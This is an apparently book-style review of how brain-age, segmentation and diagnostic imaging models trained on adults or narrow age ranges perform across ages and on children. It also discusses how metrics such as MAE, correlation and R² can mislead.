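The comparison by Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce included 1,634 people, of whom 876 were cognitively normal. The cognitively normal group consisted of 535 people aged 51 to 95 from ADNI, 158 Canadians aged 20 to 86, 136 Poles aged 18 to 35, and 47 Argentines aged 33 to 72 who had been controls in a study of long COVID. The researchers prepared the scans separately for each model, following its developers' instructions as far as they could, so that unfamiliar preprocessing would not put the model at a disadvantage. The table gives the mean absolute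 errors in years.

| Model | Published MAE | ADNI (51–95) | Argentina (33–72) | Canada (20–86) | Poland (18–35) | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 6.7 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| DeepBrainNet | 4.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Pyment | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| BrainAgeNeXt | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

To keep ADNI from dominating the balanced average, the researchers drew 47 people at random from each dataset, calculated the error, and repeated this 20 times. Pyment did as well as its developers had reported. BrainAgeNeXt matched its published error only on the young Poles, who are closest in age to most of the people in its training data. ENIGMA's error was nearly twice the published figure.

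The mean error shows how each model's mistakes change with age.

| Age group | ENIGMA | DeepBrainNet | Pyment | BrainAgeNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | +14.3 | +8.6 | +1.8 | −1.3 |
| 30–39 | +8.0 | +7.6 | +0.7 | −2.6 |
| 40–49 | −1.1 | +4.0 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| 50–59 | −6.3 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| 60–69 | −11.2 | −1.9 | −2.8 | +0.8 |
| 70–79 | −15.0 | −4.6 | −4.3 | −1.9 |
| 80–89 | −18.3 | −8.4 | −6.9 | −4.4 |

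On average, ENIGMA would estimate a healthy 25-year-old at about 39 and a healthy 85-year-old at about 67. Its training data covered ages 18 to 75, so missing ages partly explain the error for people in their eighties, but the error for people in their twenties is almost as large. DeepBrainNet was trained on ages 3 to 95 and still overestimated the ages of people in their twenties by more than eight years. Including some scans from an age group is evidently not enough to make estimates for that group accurate.

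Pyment, whose training data include a cluster of people around 20, had an error of less than two years for people in their twenties. BrainAgeNeXt was accurate to within three years in every decade of age up to the seventies. It was trained mostly on adolescents and young adults, and its predictions are adjusted afterwards with a linear correction. Both models did worst on people in their eighties, so the size of the error depends on the training data and the method, not on anything peculiar to young brains.

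A single mean error for a whole sample can hide large errors at particular ages. ENIGMA's balanced mean error was −2.2 years, close to BrainAgeNeXt's −1.7, because its overestimates for young people offset its underestimates for old people. In the Canadian sample, which spans adulthood, ENIGMA's mean error was −4.2 years, but its MAE was 16.4 years.

Comparisons between decades are also partly comparisons between datasets. ADNI has nobody under 51 and the Polish study nobody over 35, so everyone in their forties came from the Canadian and Argentine groups, which together had only 205 people of all ages. To separate age from dataset, Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce fitted a regression that predicts each person's brain age gap from age, dataset and the interaction between them, with the Canadians as the reference group. They measured each effect with Cohen's f², for which 0.02 counts as small,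 0.15 as medium and 0.35 as large. Age had a larger effect than dataset for ENIGMA (1.27 against 0.18), DeepBrainNet (0.49 against 0.03) and Pyment (0.16 against 0.05). They conclude that age differences largely explain why errors differ between datasets.

That conclusion holds well for the two models with the largest errors, but not for BrainAgeNeXt, where both effects were small and the dataset effect was larger (0.08 against 0.05). Some dataset terms also stayed significant after the adjustment for age. For example, ENIGMA's estimates for ADNI volunteers were 5.7 years higher than the regression would predict for Canadians of the same age. The Polish and ADNI samples share no ages, so the adjustment depends heavily on 158 Canadians and does not cleanly separate the effects of age and dataset.

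Some of the apparent error in old age may reflect real differences between brains. Using BrainChart centiles, Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce found that cognitively normal ADNI volunteers had smaller ventricles than is typical for their age. ADNI screens its controls strictly, and the networks depend heavily on the ventricles, so a 75-year-old ADNI volunteer might receive an estimate of 71 because their brain is well preserved. The regression to the mean described earlier would produce the same estimate, and this dataset cannot show how much each contributes.

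If healthy people in their eighties have an average gap of −6.9 years, a patient whose brain has aged seven years too fast will have a gap of about zero and look normal. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce therefore advise against interpreting one person's gap in isolation. Comparing a group of patients with healthy controls of the same age is safer because both groups share the error, so it mostly cancels.

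### Young children in Singapore

Nobody in that comparison was under 18. Cheng and colleagues tested Pyment on much younger people, in a country that contributed little to its training data. (They put its training set at 34,285 scans. The 53,542 that Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce give may include scans that the developers kept for testing.)

The researchers used data from three Singaporean studies. One included 694 people aged 60 to 88 from the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, about two-thirds of whom had some cognitive impairment but not dementia. Another followed 215 healthy Chinese adults who were 55 to 85 when they joined. The third was a birth cohort of 678 children, with scans planned at 4.5, 6, 7.5 and 10.5 years. They first applied the model unchanged, then fine-tuned it on part of each group and tested it on the rest, rotating until every scan had been in a test set.

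| Group | Unchanged: r | Unchanged: MAE (years) | Fine-tuned: r | Fine-tuned: MAE (years) | Same guess for everyone: approximate MAE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 60–88 | 0.74 | 3.99 | 0.74 | 3.32 | 5.2 |
| Adults aged 55–85 | 0.81 | 3.47 | 0.81 | 3.27 | 5.4 |
| Children aged 4–11 | 0.54 | 2.57 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.9 |

The unchanged model has its lowest MAE on the children, but this does not mean that Pyment works better on Singaporean children than on older Singaporean adults. The children's ages span only a few years, so even guessing the same age for all of them would give a low MAE. The last column, which is not from the study, estimates the MAE of guessing one age for everyone in a group without using the scans. For the adults, the estimate assumes that ages follow a bell curve, so always guessing the average gives an MAE of about 0.8 times the standard deviation. For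 the children, it assumes equal numbers of scans at the four planned ages. A fixed guess of seven would then be wrong by 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 3.5 years, or 1.9 years on average.

The unchanged model did clearly better than a fixed guess for the older adults, but worse than one for the children. It tended to predict an age of about ten for every child, which is nearly right for the oldest but more than double the true age of a child of four and a half. An error of 2.57 years is minor at age 70, but between 4 and 11 it can be the difference between a child in nursery and one in primary school.

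The correlation gives a better warning, but a narrow age range lowers that too, so 0.54 does not by itself prove that the model failed. The results after fine-tuning are stronger evidence. For the same children, the correlation rose to 0.94 and the MAE fell to about a third of the fixed guess's error, so the scans contained plenty of information about age that the original model did not use. The predictions before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.91 in one group of older adults and 0.92 in the other, but only 0.57 among the children.

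With the fine-tuned model, Cheng and colleagues found that children whose brain age gap grew faster between 4.5 and 7.5 years did better at 8.5 on a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response. With the unchanged model, they found no significant association with any of the children's cognitive scores. In older adults, a growing gap went with a faster decline in executive function (planning and self-control) both before and after fine-tuning.

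The children differ from most of Pyment's training data in country and ethnicity as well as age. The older Singaporeans also differ in country and ethnicity, but the model handled them well, which points to age as the main cause of the errors on the children. In the peer-review exchange published with *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function in Asian children*, Cheng and colleagues report a further check on 137 ADNI participants without dementia. The unchanged model had an MAE of 4.97 years on this group, so it was no worse on older Singaporeans than on older Americans. The researchers had no similar comparison for the children. They knew of no published test of the model on children aged 4.5 to 7.5 from any ethnic group, because the best-known datasets covering those ages had been used to train it.

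Published tests on older children would not have revealed the failure. Pyment's developers tested it on unseen people aged 13 to 95. Holm and colleagues tested it on American children aged 9 to 13 and reported a low MAE, but a model that predicts about ten for every child will seem accurate on a sample of that age.

### How the age range changes the metrics

de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, studied this dependence directly. They trained the same kind of model, on the same kinds of FreeSurfer measurement, in two British datasets. One was UK Biobank, with 37,156 people aged 45 to 82. The other was Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study with 622 people aged 18 to 87. The UK Biobank model had an MAE of 4.1 years and a correlation of 0.73. The Cam-CAN model had an MAE of 7.4 years and a correlation of 0.87. By the MAE the UK Biobank model is far better, and by the correlation it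 is clearly worse.

The simplified model from the previous chapter shows how both can happen at once. As before, T is the spread of ages in the group and N the spread of the noise. If the training and test groups have the same ages, the correlation between predicted and true age is

r = T / √(T² + N²)

and the average size of the error is about

MAE ≈ 0.8 × T × N / √(T² + N²)

Both rise with T. The following results use a fixed noise of 5 years, so that the scans are equally informative in every group.

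| Spread of ages, T (years) | Example | r | MAE (years) | MAE of a fixed guess (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Most of adult life | 0.97 | 3.9 | 16.0 |
| 7.5 | UK Biobank | 0.83 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 3 | University students | 0.51 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The students have the lowest MAE, but using their scans reduces the error by only about four months compared with guessing, versus twelve years for the group with the widest age range.

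On its developers' test set of people aged 13 to 95, Pyment had an MAE of 3.90 years and a correlation of 0.975. On the healthy older adults in Singapore, its MAE was 3.47 years and its correlation 0.81. The errors are similar, and much of the drop in correlation comes from the Singapore group's narrower age range.

A third metric, the coefficient of determination or R², builds in the comparison with a fixed guess. It is calculated as

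R² = 1 − Σ (predicted age − true age)² / Σ (true age − mean age)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than predicting the test group's mean age for everyone, and a negative value means it does worse. R² was 0.53 for UK Biobank and 0.75 for Cam-CAN, so the model for Cam-CAN, the smaller study, predicted age better relative to how much the ages varied.

De Lange and colleagues also trained one model on UK Biobank participants aged 45 to 82 and tested it on groups of unseen participants with steadily narrower age ranges, ending with 65 to 82. The correlation fell at each step. The MAE first improved, because the extreme ages dropped out, and then got worse, because the remaining people were further from the average training age. In the oldest group, R² was negative. All the test participants were within the training age range and were scanned on the same machines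 and in the same country as the training participants.

The paper reports an average gap of −6.4 years for the oldest group, people over 65. Regression to the mean would make this gap negative, but its size is doubtful. The group makes up about half of the sample, so if the whole sample averages about zero, the gaps must have a standard deviation of at least six years, but the paper reports 5.3.

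Corrections for age bias make published metrics even harder to interpret. A common method fits a line to predicted against true age, then uses each person's true age to adjust the prediction. When de Lange and colleagues applied this to UK Biobank data, the MAE fell from 4.1 to 3.0 years and the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.90, with no new information from the scans. When they deliberately degraded the model by shuffling the ages of up to 75% of participants, the worst models improved most after correction. Dartora, Marseglia and colleagues (2024) note in *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* that a model that predicts 70 for everybody has an MAE of zero after such a correction.

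Papers should therefore report several other results alongside the MAE. The standard deviation of the test group's ages is the typical error from guessing the group's mean age for everyone, and R² compares the model's error with that baseline. The mean error for each age band shows whether the model guesses too old or too young, and a plot of predicted against true age would have shown the cluster around ten in the Singaporean children. All of these should be calculated from the uncorrected predictions. *A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation and its applications* (2024) also warns against comparing MAEs across studies with different age ranges, but the MAE is still the figure most papers put in their abstracts.

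### Tests that stay inside the training ages

The models compared above learned from many studies, but there is almost no evidence on how well networks trained only on UK Biobank work for young people, because researchers nearly always test such networks on people the same ages as UK Biobank participants.

*Individual variations in ‘brain age’ relate to early-life factors* (2021) is typical in testing its model on ages within the training range. The model was trained on 38,682 UK Biobank participants aged 44.8 to 82.6 and tested on 1,372 others aged 47.2 to 80.6. The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.82, and the mean absolute error (MAE) was 3.31 years. Dartora and colleagues reported MAEs between 2.13 and 4.36 years from eight earlier publications whose networks were also tested within UK Biobank. These figures are useful for choosing between network designs, but they don't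 show how large the errors would be for a 25-year-old.

Juglan and colleagues tested their UK Biobank network on outside collections, where the error roughly doubled, but they included only people aged 40 to 70. One of those collections, the Dallas Lifespan Brain Study, covers adults of all ages, so they left out younger scans that were available. Matching the ages was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of new scanners and volunteers, but it means the results don't show how large the error is below 40. The researchers report no significant demographic bias, but they compared age groups only on the task of telling men from women, and checked age prediction only for differences between the sexes.

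Juglan and colleagues' least successful network, a DenseNet, had learned almost nothing about age, so its error is close to that of a fixed guess and can serve as a baseline for the outside tests. On the Dallas volunteers, its MAE was 7.33 years and that of the best network 4.98. On healthy volunteers from a Parkinson's disease study, the figures were 6.17 and 5.13, and on IXI, a collection of scans from healthy people, they were 7.29 and 5.81. Even at ages the training data covered, the best network was only 1.0 to 2.4 years better than the DenseNet, compared with more than three and a half years in UK Biobank. The researchers calculated these errors after a linear correction for age bias, so the raw errors may be different.

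Models can also become less accurate at tasks other than age prediction when they are used on new volunteers and scanners. In *BrainNorm*, Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri (2026) trained a network of the same name on UK Biobank scans and tested it on 2,662 scans of healthy people from the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, an American cohort. In one test, the network had to match a written description of a brain region to the correct region in a scan. Without further training, it was right 91% of the time on unseen UK Biobank scans and 67% of the time on the Mayo scans. Both datasets consist mainly of middle-aged and older people, so accuracy can fall considerably even without a large change in age.

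BrainNorm also shows how a model can appear to cover ages for which it has no data. It represents each of 218 brain regions by a series of templates, one for every tenth of a year from age 10 to age 100, and estimates age by finding the templates that best match a scan. The templates start as text descriptions, which training then aligns with scans from UK Biobank only, so the template for a 15-year-old's hippocampus was never aligned with a 15-year-old's scan. The younger templates are also untested, because the test scans all come from research on ageing or on diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

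Dartora and colleagues trained on a slightly broader mix, combining UK Biobank with ADNI, GENIC (a study in the Canary Islands) and an Australian ageing study. Their participants were aged 32 to 96. Within the training cohorts, the MAE was lowest for ADNI (2.4 to 2.6 years, depending on how they split the data) and highest for GENIC (4.0 to 4.2). The youngest participants probably came from GENIC, since the other cohorts recruited older people. The higher error could mean that the network is less accurate at ages with little training data, or it could simply reflect a wider age range. The MAE alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. On an outside Japanese dataset of older adults, the error reached 5.3 to 5.6 years, a gap due more to population or scanner than to age.

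Some of this narrowness follows from advice that is right for studies of disease. *Predicting Brain Age at Slice Level* (2021) recommends that researchers aim for test sets with the same ages as the training data, because errors shift with age and could otherwise be mistaken for a finding. But if everyone follows this advice when evaluating a model, nobody measures the errors a hospital would see when scanning a younger patient. None of these evaluations covers people in their early twenties, so the best available figure for a UK Biobank model at 25 is still the calculated overestimate of about twelve years, which depends on the assumptions behind it.

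### Predicting cognition across age groups

All of these tests concern chronological age, where regression to the mean accounts for much of the error. Griffin and colleagues instead examined whether the relation between brain structure and cognition that a model learns in older people holds in younger ones. They used data from 25,170 UK Biobank participants aged 47 to 83, with 1,439 measurements from each person's scans, such as regional volumes and cortical thickness. The outcome was a single score that combined 30 cognitive measures.

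Brain structure and cognition both change with age, so a model could appear to predict cognition when it is only estimating age. The researchers therefore removed the effects of age, sex, scanning site, head size, head movement and several hundred other variables from both the scans and the scores, so regression towards an average age can't explain what remains. They then split the sample at the median age and trained elastic net models, a form of linear regression that keeps coefficients small, on the younger half, the older half or a mixture. The training sets were the same size, and the models were tested only on people they hadn't been trained on.

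| Training group | Correlation with scores in the younger half | Correlation with scores in the older half |
|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Older half | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Mixture of both | 0.089 | 0.091 |

Models trained on the older half lost 30% of the achievable correlation when tested on younger people. Models trained on the younger half did slightly better on older people than models trained on older people did. Models trained on a mixture of both performed between the other two on younger people, and the mixture made no difference for older people.

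These effects are small. A correlation of 0.100 means that brain structure accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, and 0.070 means about half of 1%. None of these models could usefully predict an individual's abilities. The difference between the two correlations was consistent, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.033, but that interval comes from dividing the same 25,170 people in ten different ways. It shows that the result does not depend on one lucky split, but it understates the uncertainty about a new sample. The researchers also rebuilt the combined score from each training group, so the models predicted slightly different targets, although this is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

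To find the brain measurements responsible, Griffin and colleagues divided the sample into four age groups and estimated how each measurement related to cognition in each group. Across 5,756 tests, no single measurement's relationship with cognition differed significantly between age groups after correction for the number of tests. The overall pattern did differ, with a correlation of only 0.16 between the estimates for the youngest and oldest quarters. Small p-values were more common than expected by chance in those two groups, but not in the two between them. A thicker cortex tended to go with lower scores in the youngest quarter and higher scores in the oldest. This suggests that there are many weak differences spread across the brain, rather than a few regions whose role changes.

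The models trained on older people also needed stronger coefficient shrinkage to avoid fitting noise. Griffin and colleagues suggest that high blood pressure, diabetes, heart disease and early degeneration add variation in older people that obscures the underlying relation. They did not exclude participants for poor health, and they propose testing this idea by repeating the analysis in healthier people.

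Nobody in the sample was under 47, so the "younger" half is middle-aged. The loss appeared between groups whose average ages differ by perhaps fifteen years, in one country and on identical scanners. The study cannot establish whether the loss would be larger at 25, though it is reasonable to expect so. Griffin and colleagues suggest applying the same method to the Human Connectome Project's young adults, which would show whether the loss grows with the age gap.

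## Do segmentation and diagnostic models trained on adults work on children?

Segmentation models trained on adults outline adolescents' brains fairly well, even where adult-trained brain age models misjudge age, but they do not work well on infants. Segmentation should carry over to new ages better than age prediction does, partly because regression to the mean accounts for much of the error in brain age and has no direct counterpart in labelling voxels. To decide whether a voxel is white matter, a network also mainly needs the brightness of that voxel and its neighbours, and the border between grey and white matter looks much the same at 12 as at 60. These reasons give little assurance that adult-trained models can detect disease in children.

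### What changes in a child's scan

White matter looks bright on a T1-weighted scan largely because of myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, and newborns have little of it. *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation* (Dibble, Savardi and colleagues, 2025) divides infancy into three phases. Until about five months, grey matter is brighter than white matter, the reverse of the adult pattern. From six to nine months the two are almost equally bright, and after that the adult pattern begins to appear. A model that has learned to label the brighter tissue as white matter would swap the two tissues in a three-month-old and would find hardly any border between them in a seven-month-old. Human experts also struggle with these images, so the reference outlines for young infants are less certain.

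A newborn's cerebrum also has only about a quarter of the volume of an adult's, according to *AI segmentation requires accounting for brain size to maintain performance* (Dorfschmidt, Mak and colleagues, 2026). The usual networks learn patterns at a particular scale and perform poorly on objects much smaller than those in their training images. A scan with adult settings also captures more of an infant's neck and shoulders than it would of an adult's. Infants move more during the scan, which blurs the thin borders that segmentation depends on.

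Children's brain tumours also differ from adults' in location, type and appearance, and some healthy features of a growing body resemble adult disease. For example, children's vertebrae can be slightly wedge-shaped, and software built for adults may mistake this for a fracture.

### Children in public datasets

Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 181 public datasets of MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound and retinal photographs. Only six contained children alone, and another 26 mixed children with adults. In the 116 datasets with enough information about age, they counted about 4,600 people aged 17 or under among 489,000 patients. This is just under 1%, though most of the data come from the United States, where children are 22% of the population. For MRI, they estimated 295 adult images for every child's image, and 77% of the children's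 MRI came from a single collection of newborns with brain injury, leaving very few scans of healthy schoolchildren.

Children have fewer scans than adults, so their share of imaging examinations is a fairer benchmark than their share of the population. In a revised version of the study, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) used this benchmark, which was 4% in seven American health systems. They also tested whether cancer datasets, which contain mostly adults, explained the shortage of children's data. Excluding those datasets raised children's share of the data only to 1.1%.

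The review mostly covers data that anyone can download without the owner's approval, and more children's scans exist than it suggests. The American ABCD study of adolescent brain development has 11,865 participants aged 9 to 14, more than twice as many children as Hua and colleagues counted in all their datasets. Easy access still matters because developers use the data they can easily get. Of 46 papers that Hua and colleagues surveyed from a conference on deep learning for medical images, 37 used public data, one dealt with a problem specific to children, and 39 (85%) did not report the patients' ages.

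Patients' ages are also lost when developers merge datasets. Sixteen of the 181 datasets were repackaged from older ones, and eight of those left out ages that their sources had recorded. Hua and colleagues estimate that the data behind MedSAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, include 14 children among 8,508 patients.

### Outlining the brain at different ages

SynthSeg, a widely used segmentation tool, is a good test of the local-contrast argument because its developers trained it to ignore contrast. They generated artificial scans from outlines of adult brains in ADNI, OASIS and the Human Connectome Project, giving each tissue a random brightness. The reversed contrast in an infant's scan should therefore do little harm to its accuracy.

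Dorfschmidt and colleagues ran SynthSeg on 26,716 scans from 16 studies, covering ages from before term birth to 35 years. SynthSeg estimates the quality of its segmentations by predicting a Dice score for each of several tissues, and its developers recommend rejecting any scan whose lowest score is under 0.65. None of the 1,493 scans from infants under three months passed, compared with 71 of 217 (33%) from infants aged three to six months. The pass rate kept rising until at least age ten.

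The researchers suspected that brain size caused the failures. During training, SynthSeg's developers had stretched or shrunk each dimension of the brain by up to 20%, so the smallest artificial brain had 51% of its original volume (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), still twice the relative size of a newborn's. To test whether size was the cause, Dorfschmidt and colleagues changed the voxel size recorded in each file so that an infant's brain appeared as large as an adult's, using the lifespan curves of Bethlehem and colleagues to set the scaling factor for each age. They also cropped the image to a margin of 25 millimetres around the brain. With both changes, the pass rate for children under two rose from 36% to 91% without retraining.

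Part of the original failure, however, came from SynthSeg's grading rather than its outlines. For 57 scans of infants aged one to nine months, the researchers compared SynthSeg's outlines with ones that experts had corrected. Rescaling raised the average Dice score of the worst-outlined tissue by 0.05 but did not raise SynthSeg's grade. Adding the crop raised the grade by 0.12 without changing the Dice score. The grading network had also learned from adult-style images, and the empty space around a small head probably lowered the grades it gave. A researcher who trusted the grades after rescaling alone would have discarded good outlines. The pass rate of zero in the youngest infants therefore exaggerates how bad the outlines were.

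Rescaling made the outlines of the putamen, a deep grey-matter structure, slightly worse, because parts of the brain grow at different rates and a newborn's brain has different proportions from an adult's. It also did little for older children and young adults. The published totals imply that about 15% of scans from people over two failed before rescaling and 14% after. Some of these are probably poor scans that no tool could outline well.

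Dibble and colleagues reached a similar view of the adult tools. After a first assessment, they dropped FreeSurfer and two other standard packages from their comparison because of poor results on infants, but kept SynthSeg, which they judged satisfactory. Their own network, LODi, learns the coarse layout of the brain from adult scans and the finer detail from 677 infant scans. It did better than SynthSeg on nearly every structure. On 30 scans from two outside collections, it also did better than the same network trained only on infants. Infant FreeSurfer, a version of the software made for babies, supplied the reference outlines for both training and testing. The comparison therefore measures agreement with that software, which favours LODi because it was trained on those outlines.

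In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied unmodified adult-trained models to children. Eighteen reported worse performance, but only two of the 20 used brain MRI. The table gives Dice scores from three of the segmentation studies, by Bermudez, Candemir, Kumar and their colleagues.

| Task | Age (years) | Adult model, unchanged | After training on or adapting to children | Adult model on adults |
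|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, MRI (Bermudez) | 2–4 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Lungs, X-ray (Candemir) | Under 2 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Lungs, X-ray (Candemir) | 2–10 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lungs, X-ray (Candemir) | 11–17 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chest and abdominal organs, CT (Kumar) | 0–2 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.80–0.92 |

The unchanged adult brain model scored higher on young children than on adults, but the two groups had different reference outlines. The children's outlines were generated automatically and then corrected by an expert, which may have made them easier to match. The fair comparison is between the unchanged and retrained models on the same children, where the unchanged model scored 0.08 lower. The test set was very small, with about six of the 30 children. Laborie and colleagues note that most models lose accuracy on any outside dataset, so age is unlikely to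 fully explain every gap.

Adult models also failed on the youngest children in X-rays and CT scans of the chest and abdomen, which don't depend on myelin. Differences in size and proportions are therefore enough to make a segmentation model fail, even without changes in myelin contrast. Across these studies, adult tools work almost as well on children over about ten as on adults, are moderately less accurate between two and ten, and are unreliable below two unless someone adapts the tool or the scan. For the Singaporean children aged 4 to 11 for whom Pyment predicted an age of about ten, an adult segmentation tool would probably have produced usable but imperfect outlines.

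Not every tool follows this pattern. *Skull stripping tools in pediatric T2-weighted MRI scans* compared programs on scans in which fluid appears bright. The median Dice score of BET, an older program that relies on fixed rules, fell from 0.950 in babies under one to 0.857 in the fifth year of life. The scores of newer programs based on neural networks rose by 0.015 to 0.027 over the same ages. *Personalized White Matter Bundle Segmentation for Early Childhood* (2026) reports that TractSeg, a tool for outlining white matter pathways built on scans of young adults, gives highly variable results in children and sometimes fails to find the smaller pathways. The study proposes a replacement for ages two to eight, trained partly on outlines drawn by experts.

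Researchers often avoid the problem by using an infant tool below a certain age and an adult tool above it, but Dorfschmidt and colleagues warn that this creates another problem. If a study switches from Infant FreeSurfer to the adult version at age three, the two programs may define a region differently, which would make the growth curve jump at that age even if the brain did not change suddenly. A reference chart built this way could give the same child very different centiles before and after their third birthday.

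### Newborns and babies

Age can matter within infancy too. *Cross-Age and Cross-Site Domain Shift Impacts* (Lin, Gholipour and colleagues, 2023) tested this with diffusion MRI, using a network that estimates nerve fibre directions in each voxel from a short scan. The network was judged partly by its agreement rate, the share of voxels in which it finds the same number of fibre directions as a reference calculated from a much longer scan.

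The researchers split newborns from a British study into those scanned at 27 to 35 weeks and those scanned at 40 to 44 weeks, counting from the mother's last period. They split babies from an American study into those under 11 months and those aged 20 to 36 months. Each group had 40 infants for training and ten for testing. Networks trained on one group of American babies worked about equally well on the other, although the groups were at least nine months apart. Among the British newborns, performance fell more across a gap of weeks, and the worst results came from training on the older newborns and testing on the younger ones. This is probably because white matter changes very quickly around birth. A standard measure of its organisation rose steeply with age among the newborns and levelled off among the babies. The effect of an age gap therefore depends more on how much the tissue changes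 than on the number of months.

In *Ground-truth effects in learning-based fiber orientation distribution estimation in neonatal brains*, Lin, Kebiri and colleagues (2024) repeated the newborn experiment with two groups of 65 infants, with average ages of 35.7 and 42.4 weeks. In voxels with two fibre directions, a network trained and tested on the younger group had an agreement rate of about 28%. A network trained on the older group reached only about 18% on the same infants, a drop of more than a third from an average age difference of less than seven weeks.

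The drop was much smaller, from 55% to 50%, when the researchers used another method to calculate the reference. The usual method relies on a clear difference between grey and white matter, which newborns lack, and it detected more than one fibre direction in only 23% of voxels. Earlier research puts the true share above 60%, and the alternative method detected 61%. Part of the network's apparent age effect therefore came from a reference that did not suit newborns. In tests on the older group, the choice of reference made little difference to the drop.

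Fine-tuning on a few scans from the target group recovered much of the accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on five newborns of the target age consistently reduced the errors. The researchers also transferred networks between the American babies and the British newborns, which changed the age, scanner and scanning protocol together. When they transferred a baby-trained network to newborns, one or two scans markedly improved agreement, and increasing the number to five or ten added little. The estimated fibre directions improved by only two or three degrees. A network trained only on ten target scans did notably worse than the fine-tuned ones. Gains were smaller when a newborn-trained network was transferred to babies.

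### Tumours and strokes

Research on tumour segmentation centres on the Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS), a yearly competition that used only adult scans from 2012 to 2022 and added children's tumours in 2023. *SmaRT* (2025) is typical of recent work on the gap between adult and children's tumours. It trained a model on 1,290 adult gliomas, the most common type of tumour that starts in the brain, and treated 464 children's gliomas as a separate, more varied population that the model had to adapt to.

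Models trained on children show how accurately AI can segment children's brain tumours. In the 2025 children's competition, the network in *Towards Reliable Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) led the validation stage with Dice scores of 0.93 for the whole tumour, 0.83 for the part that takes up contrast dye and 0.76 for fluid-filled cysts. *Frequency-Aware Ensemble Learning for BraTS 2025 Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) reports an average of 0.83 over six tumour regions for a standard network and 0.856 for the same network with adjusted starting settings. A model trained on adults may find most of a child's tumour and still do much worse than these models on the smaller regions, which can matter for treatment.

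*From Adult Renal Masses to Pediatric Wilms Tumors* (2026) tested an adult-trained MRI model on Wilms tumours, a childhood kidney cancer. The adult model had a median Dice score of 0.85, against 0.90 for a model trained on children. The medians are close, but a quarter of the adult model's scores were below 0.64, while three-quarters of the child model's were 0.86 or higher. The adult model outlined no tumour in four children. The child model had an advantage because it was trained on other patients from the same dataset, with similar scanners and the same style of outlining.

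For brain lesions, Laborie and colleagues describe a study by Lhermitte and colleagues that trained three networks on adult strokes and tested them on 20 children aged one to four whose strokes had caused cerebral palsy. The networks' Dice scores were 0.54, 0.68 and 0.79 on adults, and 0.40, 0.48 and 0.57 on the children. The best network on adults was also the best on children, but its score fell the most. These children were about the same age as those in the whole-brain study, where the adult model scored 0.82. A stroke can occur anywhere in the brain and take any shape, so a network can rely less on anatomy to outline a stroke than to outline a brainstem.

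*Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* describes a model that uses MRI scans taken without contrast dye to predict whether a brain tumour would take up the dye. On children's tumours, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on tumours that do and do not take up dye) was 0.74, the lowest among its test datasets. The confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.90, so the true value could be close to guessing (0.5) or as good as in adults. Ages were known for only 51% of the test patients, because the adult BraTS data come with ages removed.

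### Finding disease

To test how a diagnostic model fails on children, Hua and colleagues chose cardiomegaly, a condition that depends on proportions. Cardiomegaly is an abnormally large heart, which looks wide relative to the chest on an X-ray. Healthy young children have larger hearts for their chests than adults do, so doctors use a higher threshold for them.

The researchers trained one network on each of four mostly adult X-ray collections, two American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese. They set each network's cut-off to best balance missed cases against false alarms in adults. They then applied the networks to healthy children up to ten years old from a Vietnamese hospital, so every positive result was a false alarm. False alarms were more common in younger children, with a correlation of −0.93 between age and the false-positive rate. In healthy adults, the rate showed no consistent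 trend with age. Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, put the error rate in infants at close to 50%, which would mean that such a model wrongly flags about half of healthy babies.

The trend appeared in networks trained on each of the collections, including the Vietnamese one, so a difference in country cannot explain it. Matching the brightness and contrast of the children's images to the adults' did not remove it. The networks had learned what a normal adult heart looks like, which improving the images cannot correct.

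Commercial software shows the same weakness. Laborie and colleagues describe a study of a chest X-ray product with a reported accuracy of 97% to 99% in adults. Its accuracy was 87.5% in 2,273 children, and 81.5% of the wrong results came from children aged two or under. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when the researchers excluded that age group and the heart-size finding.

However, performance can also drop in adolescents. On chest CT scans of patients aged 12 to 18, commercial software detected 26% to 39% of lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer, depending on how thin the image slices were. Reported figures for adults range from 68% to 100%. Adolescents' lungs are close to adult size, but many of their nodules were smaller than the software was built to find. When those were excluded, detection rose to between 49% and 68%. In another study, of children aged 4 to 17, the nodules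 averaged 5.4 millimetres, against 11.0 in adults. A deep learning system detected 95.5% of nodules in adults but 53.1% in the children, while an older system based on hand-designed features dropped less, from 83.9% to 68.4%.

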